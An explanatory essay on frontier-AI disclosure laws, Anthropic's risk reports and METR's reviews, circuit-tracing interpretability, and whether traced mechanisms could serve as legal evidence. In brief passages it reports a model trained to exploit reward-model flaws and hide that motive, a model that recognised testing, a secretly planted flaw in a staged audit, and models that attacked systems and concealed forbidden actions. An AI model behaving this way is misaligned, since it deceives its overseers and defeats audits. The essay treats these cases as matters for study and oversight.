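California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047 (2024), which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 follows their recommendations, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The legislators did not think disclosure was enough by itself. Their findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that safety will also depend in part on developers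 taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

Politics explains some of this retreat, but there was also a technical obstacle, because legislators can't sensibly set a pass mark for a test that nobody knows how to build. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on them.

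Disclosure duties can require a company to write down what it tested and what it found. An official can then easily check whether the company published a framework and filed an incident report on time. Disclosure may also make stricter rules possible later. Cotra argues that companies and outside scientists cannot work out shared safety standards until they know what each developer currently does and how well it works.

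### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team based at Stanford University, measures how much companies tell the public. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator a company satisfied. The indicators cover how the company built its flagship model, what properties the model has, and how the model is distributed and used after release.

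The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because the researchers introduced new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But the five large American developers in the index also scored low, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models after release.

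These scores date from just before SB 53 took effect, so they don't show whether the law has made companies more open. IBM scored 95 for documenting its model thoroughly, which doesn't mean that its engineers can trace how the model arrives at an answer. As with the Dutch algorithm register, much of the information comes from the organisation it describes, and outsiders often can't verify it.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

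Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discloses more about risk than most of its competitors. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight numbered claims. Claim 3, for example, is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. This structure helps critics identify exactly which step seems weak. But a reader cannot repeat the assessment or inspect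 the training, and one of the main models in the report was never released.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

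The public version omitted some of what they read, including examples that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who studied all 186 public pages could therefore have overrated the monitoring and would have had no way to discover the mistake.

Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access. They relied solely on the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check. The public still has to rely on the reviewers' account of what the withheld examples contained.

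An earlier review shows that a reader with access can find flaws in a developer's argument. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from a model automating research and development was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. When a company publishes only its conclusion, readers can't tell whether the argument for it is adequate, even if the conclusion is accurate.

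In the autumn, METR got far more access, including unreleased models' benchmark scores and interviews with researchers, to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. But the public saw less of the basis for its findings this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still say where its conclusions depended on redacted material.

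In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2, and added in the private version that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor.

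Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, because publishing instructions for faster AI development could itself increase the risk. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that others can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that disclosure will never be complete. For example, when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

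### Disclosure as a substitute for understanding, or as a record

Critics of disclosure duties can point out that a company may produce hundreds of accurate pages about a model it does not understand, and that this may reassure people too much. The duties can also give companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so publishing a modest one is legally safer.

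Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the framework as weaker than the policy and without any binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separation as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, since a company that risks a fine for every departure from its own policy will hesitate to experiment with ambitious safeguards. Even so, the state can enforce the compliance framework but not the main policy, where Anthropic makes its strongest commitments.

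The case for disclosure is that it creates a record others can use against the company. In its August risk report, Anthropic admitted that for eleven months it had run its contractors' chats without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to this admission, after most of the press had concentrated on the misalignment rating. Readers could see that this was a serious lapse without understanding the inside of a neural network, and regulators and customers can now ask Anthropic how it happened.

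Such a record is useful when its statements are specific enough to be proved false. An employee or an auditor with the logs could refute the claim that "the filters ran on every conversation." "The risk is low" is much harder to refute, and under SB 53 a company could defend it as a reasonable opinion held in good faith. Cotra finds that most of what companies now say about the risk of losing control of AI is too imprecise to verify or disprove. New York's Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to ask for specific statements, such as what share of a model's internal use the developer monitors and how many planted violations the monitoring caught.

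## Tracing the computation inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out how a model arrives at an answer, which none of the disclosure laws requires a developer to know. Researchers split a network's activity into parts, work out what each part responds to, trace how the parts affect one another, and then change some of them to see whether the output changes as predicted. They call this reverse engineering, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

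In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers using this approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic had released five months earlier.

One of the researchers' test sentences is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Haiku might do something similar, or it might have memorized the answer from a sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so they had to look inside the model to tell which it does.

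### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They alternate with layers of units called neurons, which process the information at each token separately.

Looking for concepts in single neurons worked fairly well for image models between 2014 and 2020. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that researchers found neurons for cars and wheels, and that the car neuron drew on wheel neurons responding to the area below the car. This was harder in language models, where a few neurons matched one word or concept but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

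The probable cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and three concepts. It could represent Texas as (1, 0), rabbits as (0, 1) and poetry as (0.7, 0.7), where the numbers are the two neurons' activity. The first neuron then responds to both Texas and poetry, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which one a text is about. This works because few texts are about both Texas and rabbits, so (0.7, 0.7) nearly always means poetry.

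### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the model's activity x at one point, turns it into a much longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc · x + b₁)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in a is the activity of one "feature", and each column of W_dec is the pattern of neurons that goes with it. In its simplest form, training adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

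‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy, and the second penalizes activity in the features. In the tiny network, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of Texas plus 0.7 of rabbits, with an activity penalty of 1.4λ, or as 1.0 of poetry, with a penalty of 1.0λ. Both copies are exact, so training favors the poetry feature because its penalty is smaller. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate.

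Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. By 2024 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music genres that express discontent. When the company amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be a small fraction.

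A sparse autoencoder can show which concepts are present at one point in the model, but not how a layer computed them. For that, Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, which takes a neuron layer's input and predicts its output. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and every later one:

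a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k from 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the activity that layer ℓ reads, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's prediction of the neurons' real output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold to zero. The training loss again has two parts:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

The first sum runs over all layers and the second over all layers and features. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how active they are. Multiplying by the size of a feature's output weights prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking activities and enlarging weights.

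The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would mean a perfect copy.

### From features to a graph

Replacing a model's neurons with the transcoder's features produces a "replacement model" that people can partly read. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a replacement model imitates the original, using a smaller research model with 18 layers. The two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, on which it was at least 80% confident.

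An imitation that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt they study, the researchers add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes" and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

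The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which links the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error nodes to the possible next tokens. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. If the "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "say Austin" feature, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. Suppose the "say a capital" feature contributes another 1.2 and nothing else contributes. The "say Austin" feature then receives 3.2 and becomes active if that is above its threshold.

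Like SHAP, this method divides a total among contributors, but the contributors include steps inside the model as well as its inputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. An algorithm removes the weakest, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and makes the explained share of the behavior fall by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain. Researchers read these in an interactive viewer and group similar features by hand, such as several that all concern Texas.

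### How Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas sentence, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that promote saying the name of a capital. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". This looks like the two steps a person would take, but at this stage it was only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model.

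Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity of features in Haiku itself, after deciding how to label and group them. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

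In the most persuasive test, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The researchers showed that Haiku's answer depends on a representation of the state by changing only that intermediate step and leaving the prompt alone. A counterfactual explanation based on changing the prompt could not have shown this. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" also produces "Sacramento", but it would do the same in a model that had memorized which state capital goes with each city.

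The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so Haiku seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorized shortcut. The explanation "the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is therefore true but incomplete.

Other parts of the computation remained unexplained. The error nodes have no known meaning. The researchers took the attention patterns as given, so they could not explain why the model moved information from one word to another. They also found a late feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" even when it is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are not sure of this or of why the features are so common.

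### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

When Haiku was asked in which year World War II ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to a feature that was active just after "(B)", but it omitted the key step of how the model identified 1945 as correct. Much of that step depends on attention. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

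In another case, Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. The method's failure on unusual text is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to trick a model often use such text.

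The experiments partly support the graphs. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature at a time in the original model and compared the effect on a second feature with the strength of the graphs' link between the two. The correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well over the next few layers and much less well in later ones. The researchers also usually tried their interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than a single planned test would.

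The work is also slow. A trained person can sometimes spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even prompts of a few dozen words take a few hours of human effort. At one hour each, 10,000 graphs would take one person about five years of full-time work, and only about 2,500 would be informative.

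### One answer and the whole model

At best, these methods can show that a particular internal step influenced a particular output. This is more than feature scores or a model's own description of its reasoning can show, because the researchers changed the step and observed the result. But each graph explains the choice of a single token, which is enough for "Austin" only because the whole answer is one word. A 300-word rejection letter would require hundreds of graphs, and somebody would still have to work out how they fit together.

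Findings from one prompt are also hard to generalize. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split what looks like one function into many narrow features, each active in only some contexts. A mechanism that researchers find in one prompt may therefore operate in another through features they have never examined.

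One could try to avoid this by reading the fixed connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for the narrow task of adding two-digit numbers. But across the whole model, many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect on any output. Statistics about which features occur together can filter out many of these connections, but can also remove real ones through which one feature keeps another inactive.

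Researchers can sometimes learn about a model's general tendencies. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to keep this motive secret. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. One of the model's odd habits was adding a rhyme about its own poem. Suppressing the feature for those flaws, along with related features, cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

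In that case the researchers already knew the hidden motive. If they had not known it and had found nothing, they could have concluded very little, because the method misses so much. Lindsey and colleagues expect that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" against the view that a model is dangerous. An inspector can therefore use these tools to show that a model has a particular flaw, but not to certify that it has none.

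### What the tools are used for in late 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits too, using tools the company released in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Groups including Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire have since collaborated on replications and extensions, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes an open library for this work, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models.

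Two of the best-known teams have given up full reverse engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had been influenced partly by Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that could tell it was being tested. This is a problem for an audit, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. To study this, Anthropic's researchers used steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activity inside the model while it runs. Nanda concluded that simple steering, which requires no map of the circuits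 involved, had done better than more complicated methods.

Anthropic had also tried interpretability in a staged audit. One team secretly introduced a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Amodei reports that several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The others evidently succeeded without them, so the exercise shows that the tools can help, but not how much.

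In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. It had originally aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail. Its practical aims are to detect misaligned behavior that does not show in a model's text, and to find the causes of unwanted behavior after it happens.

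Lindsey's main reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate such incidents, where it often matters what the model was representing internally when it acted.

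The newer tools suit these aims. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which estimates what concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. Another technique trains Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary sentences, according to Anthropic's page on the team's research. Sentences are much quicker to read than a graph with thousands of links, but a reader has to trust that the translation is accurate. The team has not abandoned older tools such as sparse autoencoders, which its researchers still called "a valuable tool" in June 2026.

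### Is a full account worth pursuing?

Amodei's April 2025 essay is the best-known case for ambitious interpretability research. He argues that people cannot rule out deception by a model, or reliably block dangerous uses, without seeing how it works. He adds that lenders cannot use some models for mortgages because the law requires explanations. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, like an MRI scan in medicine. He fears that very powerful AI will arrive first, and he wanted Anthropic's tools to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In October 2026, METR doubted whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that this goal was still some way off.

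*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers a few weeks later, argues that the aim itself is mistaken. Large networks may be complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which models tend to be dangerous.

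The AI Frontiers commentary also describes a long record of disappointments. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the trained model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion parameters did one task, and the team's explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The commentary concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and argues for studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, which researchers can use to monitor and steer a model without knowing its circuits.

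This is a strong objection to seeking a complete account of a frontier model, and the decisions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are consistent with it. But the commentary's verdict on returns is too harsh, and it doesn't discuss the circuit-tracing papers, which had appeared seven weeks earlier. In that work, Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Haiku does not plan its rhymes, but they found features for "rabbit" active before the model began the line that ended with that word. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A short explanation of one output can be correct even if no short explanation of the whole model exists.

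Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, take a position between the two. They propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads someone to make a different decision, and whether anyone has tested that the decision helped. They want researchers to name who could act on a finding and to compare their methods with simpler ones. On one benchmark, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Orgad and colleagues still think that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment from outside, and they defend exploratory work that has no immediate use.

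Their test seems the most useful of the three for judging the Dallas result, which was good science but changed no decision about Haiku. A practical obstacle is that most of these methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which the companies behind many of the most powerful models do not share. Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to require inspections of this kind because it is unclear what a law should make companies do. He would instead have governments require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

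## Whether a traced mechanism could serve as legal evidence

Suppose a rejected job applicant sues, and her expert testifies that a circuit in the hiring model lowered her score because of a gap in her CV. The model's provider files a description of a different circuit to show that the model ignores such gaps. A judge or an official who never saw the experiments has to decide which account to believe. Anthropic's researchers supported their explanation of the Dallas answer by activating the "California" features, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". A judge would also want to know how often such explanations are wrong, and whether another expert would have reached the same one.

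### What a court or an authority would ask

American federal courts have a well-developed test for scientific evidence. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the party offering an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that judges once asked whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the principles behind the evidence, but now have to assess reliability themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave them a list of factors to consider.

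| *Daubert* factor | How circuit explanations fare |
|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers can change a component and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| Known or potential error rate | Nobody has one for circuits in frontier models |
| Standards for using the method | Only proposals so far |
| Peer review and publication | Mixed; some leading papers appeared on a company's own site |
| General acceptance | Researchers dispute how much circuits explain |

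Circuit explanations do better on testability than on the other criteria for legal evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition under which a mechanistic explanation is valid only if it refers to real parts of the network, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply similar standards to AI output that a party presents without an expert, such as a facial recognition match introduced by someone who only ran the software. Under the revised draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether the output can be reproduced or audited, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that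 the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and show a low error rate. The party could therefore satisfy the judge with either a traced mechanism or a good validation study.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. The committee decided in May to study it further, which means a wait of more than three years at best, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project.

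The AI Act has no equivalent of *Daubert* for technical files. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, but does not require a second analyst to reach the same description. An authority relying on a circuit would still need much the same things as a court: compatible conclusions from competent analysts, a known error rate, evidence that the circuit applies to the case at hand, and an explanation that a layperson can use.

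### Many correct explanations of one network

Two analysts can disagree even if neither has made a mistake. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are at least two ways to program this:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual methods could identify the one way a small network computed XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logic steps in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm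 predicted. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

This is a demonstration on small networks, not a proof about all networks. Among the networks small enough to search, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some hope for language models, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in them.

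*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between two peer-reviewed studies, which reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behavior. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls what the model does. Such an explanation is enough for an engineer who wants to remove a fault, but whether it is enough in a lawsuit depends on where the valid explanations differ. If every valid explanation of a hiring model includes the gap in the applicant's CV, the judge doesn't have to choose among them. If only half do, each side can hire an expert to present a different valid explanation, and the employer can choose the one that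 suits it, as a bank can with feature scores.

### One task analyzed 15,840 times

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the choice of method would change a filing under the AI Act. It tested GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, on working out which person a sentence refers to, for example by completing "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna".

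To find the circuit responsible, an analyst has to make a series of technical choices. Mahale varied seven of them and took every option from a published implementation:

- how to rank the model's connections by importance (seven options);
- what to substitute for a component's activity when switching it off (seven);
- which altered sentences to take the substitute from, if the method needs them (four);
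- how to measure whether the circuit performs the task (four);
- which cut-off to use in setting the circuit's size (three);
- which version of the prompts to use (two);
- which random sample of prompts to draw (five).

These made 18,480 valid combinations, or specifications. One of the seven ranking methods crashed every time, even though it came from the software library Mahale was using and the task was that library's standard example. That left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the cut-off in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

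A fixed program that used no language model turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file. The main version reported whether the circuit was mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale committed to the analysis plan and thresholds before the main run.

The flip rate F is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

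F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of specifications that produced a statement, and n_c is the number that produced statement c. If four of ten analysts reach one statement, three reach a second and three reach a third, the sum of n_c(n_c − 1) is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24, and N(N − 1) is 90. F is then 1 − 24/90, or 73.3%. Mahale's specifications disagreed on 73.2% of pairs, against a threshold of 20% set in advance.

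Mahale also proposes a criterion for when a claim is stable enough to file:

π* = max(n_c) / N ≥ 1 − α

Here π* is the share of specifications that produce the most common statement, and α is the share of disagreeing specifications that the authority will tolerate. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require agreement of 95%, 90% and 80%. Of the 7,561 specifications, 3,107 (41.1%) produced the most common statement, "early layers, distributed". Even 80% agreement would have required 6,049. Another 28.5% produced "late layers, sparse", so a provider could have filed either of two contradictory statements and defended every setting used to produce it.

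The circuits themselves had little in common. For each pair, Mahale divided the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either circuit. The median was 4%, roughly the result for two circuits of 200 connections each that share 15.

Simpler statements did not solve the problem. Mahale tested versions meant for affected people, which begin with the part of the input that the circuit draws on. The coarsest version had only two possible answers, yet 39.5% of pairs of specifications still disagreed. In that version, 72.9% of specifications gave the more common answer, the closest any version came to 80%.

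Standardizing one of the choices would not be enough either. If everyone measured performance in the same way, the flip rate would fall to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice would leave it above 70%. If a regulator prescribed all seven, analysts would agree almost automatically, but because they had followed the same instructions, their agreement would not show that those instructions lead to the right mechanism.

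### How far the result reaches

The 73.2% figure is too high as a measure of disagreement about where the mechanism is, because much of it comes from differences in circuit size. The specifications selected circuits of 10 to 10,000 connections, and the statements mention size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate dropped to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold. That rate is an average, and the results varied by size. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all gave the same statement, but so did random selections of that size, so their agreement means little. At smaller sizes, the flip rate for the main version of the statement ranged from 34% to 58%.

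The circuits also did better than randomly chosen sets of connections of the same size, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%. Circuit discovery therefore finds something real about the model, but the results were not stable enough to pass Mahale's criterion.

The discarded specifications are a bigger weakness. Mahale lost 52.3% of those that ran, but the loss was 0.3% for one of the four performance measures and 78% for another. One measure therefore supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. Since π* counts every specification equally, a different mix could have changed both the most common statement and its share.

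Another objection is that different circuits may do the same job. If so, two analysts who file different circuits have merely described interchangeable parts of the model. Mahale answers this by checking which sentences each circuit gets right. Two circuits gave matching verdicts, both right or both wrong, on 60.3% of sentences. Circuits with the same success rates but unrelated mistakes would match on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

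κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable. It doesn't prove that they represent different mechanisms, because two incomplete copies of one mechanism could also fail on unrelated sentences. Mahale had also predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behavior did. That held overall, but not consistently once size was fixed.

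The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. It also tested a different family of methods from the attribution graphs that Anthropic used on Haiku, so it doesn't measure how stable those graphs are. Most judges would care whether the model relied on a gap in a CV, not whether the circuit is in the early or late layers. Analysts might agree that the model relied on the gap even if they placed the mechanism in different layers.

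### Proposals for auditing the explanations

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines for auditing this kind of work, as biologists did for reporting gene-expression experiments. In their early examples, researchers would try an explanation on new and altered inputs, report failures as well as the best cases, run the same method on a random model to see whether it also "finds" something there, and confirm correlations by intervening. They also propose a public platform for replications and negative results, which are often scattered across forums and chat servers. They warn against treating the guidelines as proof of quality, and think nobody should rely on an audit system until it has been tested in practice.

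Mahale's criterion could be one such guideline. The provider would list every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report π* along with the claim. An authority could apply the criterion without deciding which analysis is correct. But because the provider could leave out choices that give inconvenient results, an independent analyst or a standards body should compile the list instead.

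An authority needs more than agreement. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements, with the work divided among different people. Experts in the field where the model is used, such as medicine, would define what counts as safe. Technical auditors would find and validate the relevant circuits. Someone would then translate the explanation into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behavior it covers. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors would check that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

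The same paper finds that current methods fail two of the eight: locating circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with a measured coverage. The second failure would be a particular problem in court. An expert could testify that a "career gap" feature lowered the applicant's score. But if the traced part accounts for 30% of the reduction, the other 70% might have come from her qualifications. Without a coverage estimate, the judge would not know how much of the reduction had been traced.

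### The case for relying on evidence from inside the model

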